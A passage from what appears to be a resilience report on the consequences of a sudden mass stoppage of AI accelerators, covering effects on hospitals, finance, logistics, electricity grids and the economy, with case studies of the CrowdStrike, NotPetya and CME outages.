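No regulator appears to have published an exercise that assumes the loss of an AI supplier. The closest is a stress test that the Bank of England started in April 2026. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a scenario of disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties, with the main findings due in summer 2027. A cloud failure is harsher than the loss of an AI supplier in one way, since it can stop the ordinary servers that banks use for their basic records. But a firm can prepare for a cloud failure by keeping a copy of its systems with another cloud company, which might not help in a mass stoppage of AI accelerators.

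JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI* describes a parliamentary committee's call for AI-specific stress tests. The committee also asked the government to designate the main AI and cloud companies as critical third parties, which would bring them under financial regulators' oversight. The proposed tests would prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI, not for a loss of access to AI. In its reply, the Bank of England pointed to work with industry on the risk of relying on a few model providers.

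*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models for everyone in June 2026. The US government had required it to obtain licences before offering them to any foreign person, and Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. This was less severe than mass throttling would be, because the chips still worked and users could turn to other models. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well users coped.

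### Warehouses, freight and customs

Logistics has no survey comparable to those for hospitals and banks. Rakotoarimanga (2026) argues in *Compute Concentration and Systemic Risk in the Digital Economy* that logistics, finance and healthcare all rely on a few computing suppliers and that a long outage at one could disrupt all three, but gives no figures on AI use. The assessments below are therefore inferences from how these systems usually work.

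Warehouse robots would probably keep working. Robots that carry shelves steer with onboard computers, while a control program in the building or on ordinary cloud servers assigns their jobs. Robot arms that pick up mixed goods need neural networks to interpret camera images. The networks usually run on a small accelerator in or near the robot, because waiting for a distant data centre would slow every movement. A rule intended for large training runs would probably not apply to such chips.

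If the fault did reach automated warehouses, the results could be worse than in most offices. Some of these warehouses stack goods so densely that there are no aisles, so staff couldn't take over the picking. Such warehouses depend heavily on AI chips but are only slightly exposed to a stoppage in data centres.

Demand forecasting can withstand a short outage. A retailer might calculate each night how much of every product its shops will need over the next two weeks. If the calculation fails, the previous night's forecast is nearly as good, and after three days it is still usable for most goods. After 30 days it would have run out, and the retailer would have to base its orders on recent sales or a simpler statistical model. This would probably mean more empty shelves and more wasted fresh food.

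Route planning should continue on ordinary processors. Some companies use accelerators to get better routes faster, but they could return to slower software or reuse the previous day's routes.

Customs paperwork is much more exposed. Import brokers can use language models to read invoices, suggest the tariff code for each product and fill in declarations, which staff then check. In a hypothetical brokerage, 40 staff who each take 20 minutes to complete a declaration by hand can finish 960 in an eight-hour day. If AI triples their output, they can finish 2,880.

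If the brokerage loses its AI for three working days, it falls behind by 1,920 declarations a day, or 5,760 in total, which is two days' normal work. If the staff were already busy and can work only 10% faster than usual afterwards, they clear 288 extra declarations a day and need 20 working days to catch up. In a 30-day stoppage, the brokerage would need 80 more trained people to keep pace, while its competitors were looking for them too.

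AI dispatch agents, a newer use, answer emails and calls from trucking companies, offer them loads and book collection times. The agents would stop within minutes if their supplier lost its chips. Trucks already on the road would carry on, so the first effect would be fewer new bookings, and human dispatchers could handle the most urgent ones by phone. A company that still employs most of its dispatchers would cope much better than one that has let them go.

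### What would fail, and when

The table applies the three tests to the main uses. No survey has measured the answers directly, so the entries are judgements about typical systems, and individual organisations will differ. "Minutes" means the AI tool itself stops almost at once if its supplier relies on the affected chips.

| Use | Needs data-centre accelerators? | Does the service stop without it? | Practised fallback? | Likely failure in the reference case |
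| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical notes | usually | no, but visits take longer | yes, typing | minutes; backlog within days |
| Flagging urgent scans | sometimes | no, but some urgent scans wait | yes, reading without AI | minutes at some hospitals |
| Deterioration alerts | rarely | no | yes, bedside checks | mostly none |
| Drafting patient messages | yes | no | yes, staff write them | minutes; backlog within days |
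| Patient chatbots | yes | the chat does | partly, phone lines | minutes |
| Fraud scoring | rarely | no | fixed rules, if the bank has kept them | mostly none |
| Executing trades | rarely | no | varies by firm | mostly none |
| Reading loan documents | yes | no, but decisions slow down | yes, staff read them | minutes; backlog within days |
| Bank customer chat | yes | the chat does | call centres, rarely at full load | minutes |
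| Coding agents | yes | no | partly, writing code by hand | minutes; delays within days |
| Warehouse robots | rarely, chips are on site | only if the on-site chips fail | poor in dense warehouses | mostly none |
| Demand forecasts | sometimes | no | yes, earlier forecasts | after a week or more |
| Route planning | rarely | no | yes, earlier routes | mostly none |
| Customs declarations | yes | no, but goods may wait | partly, too few staff | minutes; backlog within days |
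| Dispatch agents | yes | new bookings slow down | partly, human dispatchers | minutes |

Many uses would fail within minutes, but few of these failures would be dangerous in a 4-hour stoppage. The exceptions are mostly medical, such as an unsuspected bleed on a scan at the back of the reading queue. A 3-day stoppage would turn small delays into backlogs, and the customs example suggests that some would last far longer than the stoppage itself. In a 30-day stoppage, the main shortage would be staff, because many organisations would need extra people for the same kinds of work.

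These effects would occur if a supplier lost all its capacity. If it kept some unaffected chips, service would be slow or partial and the backlogs would be smaller.

### What the surveys miss

Staff often use AI that their employer doesn't know about. The hospital survey went to chief executives, who were supposed to pass it to whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT. That person can list the software the hospital has bought, but probably not the chatbots that doctors open on their own phones. In the American Medical Association's survey, the most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, which 39% of doctors reported. The hospital questionnaire lists 16 uses but leaves out both this one and translation, so a hospital could lose them without having planned for it.

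AI inside suppliers' software is harder still to trace. A hospital buys a record system, whose maker may rent a model from an AI company, which in turn rents accelerators from a cloud company. The hospital has a contract only with the record system's maker. Even "self-developed" AI can depend on the same chain. About half of the hospitals that used AI reported developing some of it themselves, but Richwine and colleagues think that most of these had adapted commercial models, for example by writing their own instructions for them. The Financial Stability Board similarly found that some financial firms describe a modified outside model as internal, while others describe it as third-party.

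These hidden links make simultaneous failures more likely. Richwine and colleagues report that 53% of hospitals use Epic's record system, and that these hospitals are about 20 percentage points more likely to have generative AI than similar hospitals with other systems. If Epic's AI features stopped, neighbouring hospitals would probably lose the same tools at the same time.

Surveys also provide little evidence of whether fallback plans work. In the British survey, 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. According to 凤凰网, 24% said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. A supplier could truthfully promise a backup in a second data centre without mentioning or knowing that both sites would install the same faulty update.

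A backup plan can also work for one organisation but fail when everyone needs it at once. Temporary staff and telephone interpreters are sensible backups for an ordinary outage, but in a mass stoppage thousands of hospitals and companies would call on them in the same hour. An organisation's own employees are a more reliable backup, provided they can still do the work at a reasonable speed after years of leaving it to AI.

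## What past mass computer failures did to hospitals, finance and transport: case studies

Three computer failures since 2017 suggest how harm spreads when many organisations lose computing at the same time. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in hospitals, banks and airlines around the world. In June 2017 malware shut down the shipping company Maersk, and in November 2025 a cooling failure halted trading at CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest financial markets. None involved AI chips. All three disabled ordinary computers, which would keep running if AI accelerators stopped, so a typical victim probably lost more than it would in the reference case. The cases are most useful for showing how long recovery took and why.

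### Hospitals after the CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells software that organisations run on their computers to detect attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty update to millions of Windows machines. They crashed and could not download the fix, so staff had to repair each one by hand.

The best measurements of the consequences come from US hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a system designed to detect ransomware attacks, which checks from outside whether hospitals' internet services respond. The system probed the hospitals' internet addresses every three hours and, every two and a half hours, tested the connections through which other software requests patient records. A hospital counted as disrupted if the number of responding addresses moved at least two standard deviations from its average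 over the previous two weeks, or if its records connection stopped responding.

By this measure, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) had disruptions right after the update. The median outage in a records connection lasted 5.1 hours. Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans flagged, 58% recovered within 6 hours, but 8% took more than 48 hours.

The researchers also tried to identify what each of the 1,098 disrupted services was for. They classed 239 as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and sending documents when a patient moves between hospitals. Another 169 supported the hospitals' own work, such as staff rotas and networked printers. More than half were services that had nothing to do with patients, like donation pages, or that the researchers couldn't identify.

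The scans can't show whether a hospital used CrowdStrike's software, and a few hospitals would cross the threshold on any ordinary day. But most of the failures were clearly not coincidental. Tully and colleagues recorded 128 failures of records connections that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks. The study probably understates the disruption, because scans from outside miss many services behind firewalls. They also miss the computers on wards, which technicians may have repaired after the main servers. The study has no data on harm to patients.

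Similar faults disrupted some hospitals much more than others. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, lost access to patient records and scheduling. It cancelled all non-urgent visits but kept emergency care open, according to TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments*. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, reports that the University of Miami's hospitals stayed open and used paper orders, while a spokesperson for Henry Ford Health in Detroit said patient care was proceeding. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) notes that outages at local emergency call centres also affected some hospitals.

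Hands-on repair probably explains part of the spread. If a hospital had 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians who needed 15 minutes for each one, repairing them all would take 50 hours of continuous work. The technicians could restore the 500 most important machines in the first 2.5 hours. Teaching the repair to another 150 employees at the start would cut the total to 12.5 hours.

### Airlines and the cost of the outage

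Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Delta Air Lines took the longest of the big US carriers to recover and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Much of the delay came after its computers were working again, because pilots and cabin crew were in the wrong places and the software that reassigns them couldn't keep up with the changes.

The best-known estimate of the cost is in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Parametrix, which sells insurance against cloud outages, published it five days after the CrowdStrike update. It covers the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) except Microsoft, and a quarter of these companies had losses.

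| Industry | Estimated direct loss | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | $1,938 million | 36% |
| Banking | $1,149 million | 21% |
| Airlines | $860 million | 16% |
| Manufacturing | $36 million | 0.7% |
| All others | about $1,420 million | 26% |

The six airlines lost 1.7 days' worth of revenue, while the 130 manufacturers lost less than six minutes' worth. Dividing the manufacturers' total loss by the average of $6 million per affected company implies that only about six of them lost anything. The update disrupted all six airlines, and airlines can't sell an empty seat once the plane has left.

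The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that "direct loss" means lost revenue plus extra expenses. Parametrix used its own financial model and data from monitoring the status of 6,000 technology companies. The longer version, Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), doesn't give the model's formulas, so outsiders can't check the industry figures. The report also leaves out losses that spread to other companies. The airline figure looks low, since Delta later put its own losses at about $500 million, more than half of what Parametrix estimated for all six airlines.

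Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Large companies typically bear the first part of a loss themselves, and their policies have low limits compared with what an outage can cost. The percentages come from past studies, not from claims after this event. CyberCube separately estimated the cost to the whole cyber insurance market at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

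The industries that suffered most from CrowdStrike's update might not suffer most in an AI outage. Parametrix warns insurers not to rely on this one event when they model cloud failures, because it found that the same healthcare companies were less exposed to outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### Maersk without its computers

NotPetya, the malware that shut down Maersk, also arrived in a software update. Attackers had hidden it in MEDoc, a tax program, and a server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the infected version on 22 June 2017. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the malware started to spread five days later. It reached all of Maersk's network in seven minutes and made the infected computers unusable within about an hour.

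The effects reached the docks the same day. At Maersk's terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey, the entrance gate stopped working and hundreds of lorries queued for miles, according to a *WIRED* article by Andy Greenberg quoted in Longreads (2018). A worker at a nearby terminal had seen earlier gate failures last 15 minutes or half an hour, but this time Maersk's terminal closed for the rest of the day and police told drivers to leave. Idaho National Laboratory counts 17 terminals that had trouble with cranes or gates. Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017) reported that Maersk still couldn't take new orders the next day.

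Maersk's staff carried on by hand after the NotPetya attack. The volume of goods fell by only about 20%, according to Shepherd's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, which reports a talk by Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe. Ships already at sea could sail on with the cargo they had, which probably helped. If the gap in bookings had lasted longer, more ships would have left port part-empty.

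Snabe said that Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, a job he would have expected to take six months. Ten days can't have been enough for all of them if Infosecurity Magazine is right that Maersk built 2,000 laptops between days four and nine. Idaho National Laboratory gives a more believable timeline, in which global applications and some business functions returned after 13 days and everything else took several weeks. Maersk also hired the consultancy Deloitte, which eventually had more than 130 people working on the recovery around the clock.

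Maersk's rebuild depended on the one surviving copy of its domain controller, the server that determines who can use which systems. The copy was in the Ghana office, where the internet connection was so slow that sending it to Britain would have taken days. None of the staff there had a British visa, so one of them flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes this episode from Greenberg's article.

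Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* puts the cost of the computer failure at $250 million to $300 million, most of it in the third quarter, which began four days after the failure. A former Maersk executive later put the cost at $350 million, including $30 million for the recovery.

Lost volume accounts for less than half of the official figure. Maersk's container line carried about 29,400 forty-foot containers a day that year, at an average price of $2,005. Losing 20% of them for ten days would have cut revenue by about $118 million, and profit by less, since Maersk would have avoided some costs. Much of the rest probably came from inefficient work during the long recovery. The annual report mentions a higher cost per container, and disrupted invoicing that reduced cash flow at Maersk's freight-forwarding business.

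NotPetya also cost companies money by disrupting their suppliers. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) examined the direct victims and their customers, and found that disruption passed on to customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

### A night without futures trading

CME runs markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Its main computers are in a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, owned by CyrusOne. On the day before Thanksgiving 2025, workers there prepared the cooling towers for winter without following the procedure, according to a confidential report described in Carrier Management (2025). The cooling system couldn't cope, and the first repair attempts made the problem worse, according to a CME statement quoted in Energy Connects' *CME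 Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Indoor temperatures rose above 38°C, although it was very cold outside.

Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* that CME emailed its customers at 9:41 p.m. New York time on 27 November to say that its markets had halted. Stock futures fully reopened at 8:30 the next morning, according to Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures markets*, so the halt lasted just under 11 hours. The halt also stopped trading in gold, oil and US government bond futures. CME's markets handled an average of more than 26 million contracts a day in October.

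Some investors used other markets, but on worse terms. One fund manager who traded government bonds directly found fewer people to trade with and wider gaps between buying and selling prices. The holiday kept US activity low, which limited the harm, but the outage also came at the end of the month, when many investors need to replace expiring contracts. Doherty and colleagues report that some trading firms held back even after the restart, until they were sure the problem was fixed. CME Direct, one of the exchange's trading platforms, stayed offline for most of Friday.

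CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to use it because early information suggested the outage would be short. Moving trading there would have been complicated. Exchanges tend to keep the system that matches buyers and sellers in one place, and trading firms put their machines close to it to save fractions of a second (Insurance Journal, 2025). A move changes those distances and may require new connections.

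Waiting for a repair can look sensible at every stage and still turn out badly. Suppose that moving takes 4 hours and engineers expect to finish the repair within 1, so the exchange should wait. If the engineers still expect to need one more hour each time they report, waiting looks better every time, but after 10 hours the exchange has been closed 6 hours longer than if it had moved at once. An AI company that lost its Nvidia chips would face a similar choice about whether to start adapting its models to other chips.

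### Why recovery took longer than the fault

| Case | How fast the computers failed | When the main service returned | Slowest part of the recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US hospitals, 2024 | once they installed the update | within 6 hours at 58% of hospitals in the address scans | more than 48 hours at 8% |
| Maersk, 2017 | about an hour | 10 to 13 days | several weeks |
| CME, 2025 | during one evening | just under 11 hours | most of the next day |

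At Maersk and in many hospitals, the damage happened quickly, and most of the recovery time went to repairing machines by hand. Backlogs then added to the delay, most clearly at Delta, where one day's cancellations left crews out of place for the next day's flights. CME fits this pattern less well because the cooling fault itself lasted for much of the halt, and missed trades don't pile up like containers or postponed appointments.

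How long an organisation took to recover depended on the fault, but also on how many of its machines had failed, how many people could repair them, whether a good backup had survived and how much other work was waiting for each machine. Parametrix found that companies with cloud-based systems recovered faster from CrowdStrike's update than those that relied heavily on physical computers.

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) tracked 122 publicly reported outages in 2025. Companies resolved 55% of them within 12 hours, but the share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year in a row, partly because crews had to repair damaged cables on site. The news covers big outages more than small ones, so these shares don't describe outages in general. In a separate survey of data centre operators, 92% said human error had contributed at least slightly to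 their significant outages. The most common error was staff not following procedures, as happened at CyrusOne.

Failures as long as the 30-day version of the reference case have happened, mostly after cyberattacks. Donnellan and colleagues list two from business. The carmaker Jaguar shut down its manufacturing systems for five weeks in 2025, at an estimated cost of £1.9 billion, or £54 million a day. The retailer Marks & Spencer lost only its online sales, for 46 days, at a cost of about £300 million, or £6.5 million a day. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals that lose their usual systems in an attack work without them for more than 24 days on average. Engineers spend some of that time making sure the attackers are gone, which they wouldn't need to do after an accident.

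### How accelerators compare

AI accelerators are in far fewer places than the computers in these cases were. Five companies hold most of the world's AI compute, much of it in very large data centres, whereas Maersk alone had ports and offices in over 120 countries. Technicians resetting accelerators by hand can walk from one server to the next instead of travelling between clinics or ports.

The specialists who run large AI clusters deal with broken machines every day and can usually restart a server remotely. The servers would probably still be running, so engineers could send the correction over the network, which hospitals couldn't do with crashed Windows PCs. If that worked, the largest AI companies would probably have most of their chips back sooner than Maersk had its computers. They would lose most of this advantage if the chips couldn't accept a remote correction.

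Expertise also has limits, since the people who made CME's cooling problem worse were professional data centre operators. Donnellan and colleagues write that failures at the new AI training sites are not yet well understood. Some companies built such sites quickly and with relatively little backup equipment, although more recent ones seem to have more.

Substitutes would be harder to find than in these cases. Hospitals could write orders on paper, and CrowdStrike's update did not affect computers running Mac or Linux. After a mass stoppage, chips from other designers would still work, but they would already be in use. Companies that could get AI from only one supplier would probably lose most, as NotPetya's indirect victims did.

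If the accident destroyed the chips, the difference would be much greater. Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers when the industry was selling roughly 260 million PCs a year, so it needed less than two hours of world production. Replacing 60% of the world's AI compute would take about seven months of production, as calculated earlier.

Operators would also need help from the same few suppliers. Maersk could bring in more than 130 outside specialists because plenty of people know how to rebuild Windows systems, but only the chip's designer and the other parties that sign its updates could approve a corrected rule, and every operator would want the designer's engineers at once. Donnellan and colleagues found that only 39% of the operators they surveyed included systemic risk from third parties in their risk assessments, which suggests that most do not plan for this kind of problem. They also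 report long waits for generators, transformers and switchgear, so a stoppage that damaged a site's power equipment could keep it closed long after engineers had corrected the chips.

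## What a sudden fall in AI power demand would do to electricity grids: incident reports and simulations

Accelerators that stop computing also stop using most of their electricity, and a grid can become unstable when a lot of demand disappears within seconds. The grid covering the eastern United States could probably absorb the drop in the reference case. In July 2026, data centres there cut their demand by about 3,800 megawatts (MW) within minutes without causing a blackout. Texas has a smaller, separate grid. Whether the drop there would exceed what the operator thinks the grid can withstand depends on how many of the state's AI sites use the affected chips.

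### Why a sudden loss of demand raises frequency and voltage

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly as much as customers use from second to second. Most large generators are heavy machines that spin in step with each other, and in North America they make the current alternate 60 times a second (60 Hz). When demand suddenly falls, the surplus power speeds the generators up and the frequency rises. The frequency falls when a power station fails, because the remaining generators lose some of their stored energy and slow down (ERCOT, *Inertia*, 2018).

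The energy stored in the spinning machines, E, is proportional to the square of the frequency, so raising the frequency by 1% takes about 2% more energy. If the surplus power is ΔP and the normal frequency is f₀, the frequency initially rises at a rate of

f₀ΔP/(2E)

If the grid loses 2.6 gigawatts (GW) of demand and has 240 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, its frequency rises at 60 × 2.6/(2 × 240), or about 0.33 Hz a second. The stored energy depends on which generators are running and is lower when wind and solar supply much of the power. Kang (2026), in *Status Update*, simulated the Texas grid with about 201 and 174 gigawatt-seconds, and GE (2024) used 122. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, works with a frequency ceiling of 60.4 Hz, according to Grid Monitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025).

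| Stored energy (gigawatt-seconds) | Initial rise after losing 2.6 GW | Time to reach 60.4 Hz with no correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 240 | 0.33 Hz a second | 1.2 seconds |
| 201 | 0.39 Hz a second | 1.0 seconds |
| 174 | 0.45 Hz a second | 0.9 seconds |
| 122 | 0.64 Hz a second | 0.6 seconds |

In practice, many generators automatically cut their output as the frequency rises, and batteries can start charging. The table shows how little time they have to respond. Human operators can't react that fast, so they only deal with the remaining imbalance.

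Voltage also rises, because less power flows through the lines. Operators use capacitor banks to hold voltage up when lines are heavily loaded, and these keep pushing it up after the load has gone. Distant generators can help correct frequency but do little for voltage, so it matters whether the lost demand was concentrated in one area.

### The Northern Virginia events of 2024 and 2026

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. On 10 July 2024, their demand suddenly fell by about 1,500 MW, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. A device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches at both ends of the line kept trying to reconnect it, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut the local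 voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Data centres switch to batteries during voltage dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and after a set number, typically three within a minute, they move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 Hz in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks.

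A larger event followed two years later. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion, the local utility. A conductor pulled out of its connector, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made it overheat. Data centres first disconnected 2,970 MW of demand from the grid. According to PJM, this raised the voltage, which caused other data centres to disconnect another 1,099 MW about a minute later. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two drops, perhaps because some demand had already returned. The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. Operators brought the imbalance back within its permitted range in nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour.

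A mass stoppage could cause a similar second drop in demand. When the blocked chips stopped drawing power, the voltage would rise, and nearby data centres whose computers still worked might switch to backup power. Their users would probably notice nothing, but the grid would lose those data centres' demand too.

### How much demand Texas can lose

In December 2022, short circuits in West Texas caused homes and businesses, oil and gas sites and cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand by about 1,560 MW. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) reports that the grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, rose to 60.235 Hz and took over 12 minutes to recover. Virginia lost nearly as much demand in 2024, but the frequency there rose only a fifth as much because the eastern grid is much larger.

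ERCOT announced in June 2025 that under certain conditions the Texas grid could tolerate a sudden loss of at most about 2,600 MW of demand. According to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), engineers started from the grid's actual state at 2:47 a.m. on 12 March 2024, the most limiting case they had found in their records. Generators and batteries had unusually little room to absorb a surplus at that time. The engineers assumed that the lost demand would stay off. Scaling up the 2022 event in proportion gives a frequency of 60.39 Hz for a loss of 2,600 MW, so the limit looks reasonable, although conditions on the two nights differed.

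ERCOT has since raised the limit to 3,200 MW because new batteries can absorb more of a surplus. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) warns that exceeding this limit could make frequency or voltage unstable and cause a cascade of generators disconnecting. If too many disconnected, the surplus would become a shortage, and automatic systems might cut off homes and businesses to prevent a wider blackout.

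ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identifies four groups of large electricity users whose demand could each fall by more than 3,200 MW in a single disturbance if they were using all the power ERCOT has approved. None of them used that much in June 2026.

### How large the drop would be in the reference case

The fall in demand on one grid is

A × s × d

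where A is the power that AI sites there use, s is the share of it that goes to affected chips, and d is the fraction by which that power falls when the chips stop. The last number is below 1 because a blocked chip still draws idle power, and its server's fans and network equipment keep running. The estimates below assume that d is 0.7, which is a guess.

Suppose each running H100-equivalent uses about 1 kilowatt, including cooling, and the United States has 72% of them, its share of the compute sold by the end of 2025. American AI sites would then use about 29 GW. If a fifth of that is in Texas and 60% of the chips there stop, demand falls by 29 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 2.4 GW, which is below both the original and the revised Texas limit. But companies usually fill a site with one designer's chips, so the affected share in one state could be far from 60%. If every AI site in Texas used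 the affected chips, demand would fall by about 4.1 GW, well above the limit.

A fifth may be too high for Texas. As of May 2025, the large users ERCOT had approved had never drawn more than 3.4 GW at once, and many of them were cryptocurrency miners. The state's AI demand would have to reach 7.6 GW before a 60% stoppage removed 3.2 GW. That could happen within a few years, since Kang's planning study assumes about 15.2 GW of data centres and similar users in Texas, and AI demand would be 7.6 GW if it made up half of that.

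If half of American AI demand is on the eastern grid, demand there would fall by about 6 GW. Scaling up from the two Virginia events suggests that frequency would peak at 60.15 to 60.19 Hz, lower than in Texas in 2022. Voltage should also be manageable if the loss is spread over many states. In Virginia, the main clusters of data centres can use up to about 7.3 GW. Even if AI used all of that power, a 60% stoppage would remove about 3.1 GW, less than the grid lost in July 2026, unless a second wave followed.

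### A drop within a second compared with one over an hour

If Texas lost 2.4 GW of demand within a second, the frequency would start to rise by about 0.36 Hz a second, using Kang's figure of 201 gigawatt-seconds for the grid's inertia. If the same loss were spread evenly over an hour, demand would fall by 40 MW a minute. Generators could easily follow that, because they already follow faster changes on many ordinary mornings.

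How quickly power demand fell would depend on the fault. An authorisation that expired at a fixed time could stop every chip in the same second. A faulty update would take effect more gradually if chips installed it at different times. Training jobs would still make the fall less smooth, because a job running on 100,000 chips could go from full power to waiting within seconds of the first few chips stopping.

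### Power swings from training clusters

AI training can strain generators even when nothing has failed. The chips in a training job work in sync, so a site's power use can rise and fall with each training step. In *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, Zhang and Rose (2026) write that these rapid changes affect generators and that the problem has already occurred in the field.

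A turbine's long shaft twists slightly, and the twisting builds up if a data centre's demand varies at one of the shaft's natural frequencies. This resonance can wear out or break the shaft. ERCOT (2025) recorded a large electricity user whose demand swung by about 50 MW some 23 times a second. Zhang and Rose (2026) warn in *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration* that unrestricted swings could cause "catastrophic generator damage". Transmission lines weaken the swings, so generators close to a data centre are most at risk.

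A faulty rule that enforced half speed by repeatedly stopping and releasing all the chips on the same clock would make a whole site's power demand pulse. A bug that made chips crash and restart in a loop could cause slower swings. Partial throttling is therefore a concern as well as a complete stop, though no study appears to have tested it.

### Rules and equipment that could contain the event

Texas now requires new large computing sites to stay connected during grid disturbances, or "ride through" them. Under ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), in effect since 1 August 2026, sites must tolerate grid frequencies up to 61.2 Hz indefinitely and up to 63 Hz for about five minutes. They must also tolerate voltages up to 10% above normal indefinitely and up to 20% above for one second. These rules would make a second wave of disconnections less likely. They can't prevent the original drop in demand,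 because a blocked chip wouldn't use power even if its site stayed connected. The rules exempt sites that were operating, or far enough along in development, by 14 November 2025.

Other Texas limits are designed for failures on the grid. *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026) describes a rule for new projects that limits the loss from a failure of shared grid equipment to 1,000 MW, and a proposal to cap the total loss from any such failure at 3,200 MW. A software fault could affect several groups of data centres at once, even if each group was within the limit. Huang also reports that new transmission equipment would not solve the problem in most of the cases ERCOT tested, and that paying for very fast cuts in surplus power would not be effective either.

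At the national level, NERC has moved from advice to its strongest kind of alert. Its *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), issued on 4 May, says that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites. It lists seven actions, including modelling how these sites respond to disturbances, identifying where losing their combined demand would cause problems, and setting up direct communication with them. Grid companies had to report their progress but face no penalty for ignoring the actions. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that operators have little or no time to respond when demand drops within seconds. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of 2026. Ride-through requirements should follow in 2027, and a NERC draft recommends basing them on the Texas rules, according to Texas RE's *Large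 Load Risk*.

The cheapest protection would probably be to stagger updates. If chips in different regions installed a new rule hours apart, no grid would lose all its AI demand at once, and engineers could cancel the update after the first region's chips failed. Data centres could also charge batteries for a few minutes while their chips were down, so that their demand fell gradually.

### Restarting everything at once

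If a correction released all the chips in the same second, demand in Texas would jump by about 2.4 GW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, and the grid's frequency would fall as fast as it had risen. If it fell far enough, automatic systems would disconnect other customers. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC reported no serious trouble when the data centres returned, but warned that an uncontrolled return could cause some.

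Restoring the lost demand helps the grid only if it happens almost immediately. In Kang's simulations, the Texas grid did better when data centres reconnected within two seconds of the voltage recovering, because most generators were still producing power for them. Four hours after the loss, operators would have turned generators down, and after three days they would have switched some off. Some power stations need hours to restart, so grid operators would need to know in advance when the chips would be running again.

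Engineers could release the chips in groups, or restart them all together but delay their jobs. Adding 40 MW of demand a minute would bring back all 2.4 GW in an hour. The average chip would wait an extra half hour, which would lengthen a 3-day stoppage by less than 1%.

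## What it would cost the economy: models and worked estimates

In the reference case, a 3-day stoppage would probably cost the world $0.4 billion to $11 billion in permanently lost output, and a 30-day stoppage $6 billion to $180 billion. World output is about $330 billion a day, so even the upper figures are small next to a recession. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody has measured how well people, older software and the surviving chips could replace missing AI compute.

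### The value of idle chips

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of stopped chips by the value of an hour of chip time. In *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) use an H100 rental price index of $2.40 an hour to value the computing a company forgoes while it waits for a power connection. They argue that this is a minimum, because an owner who can't get $2.40 of value from an hour of chip time should rent the chip to someone who can. They add that the price probably understates the value of training a leading model and may overstate the value of routine work.

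Losing 60% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would idle 12 million. This would cost about $29 million an hour, or $2.1 billion over 3 days. In the reference case, 24 million would be idle, doubling the cost to about $58 million an hour, or $4.1 billion over 3 days.

The hourly price is almost as uncertain as the number of chips. The table converts several prices and costs to dollars per H100-equivalent hour.

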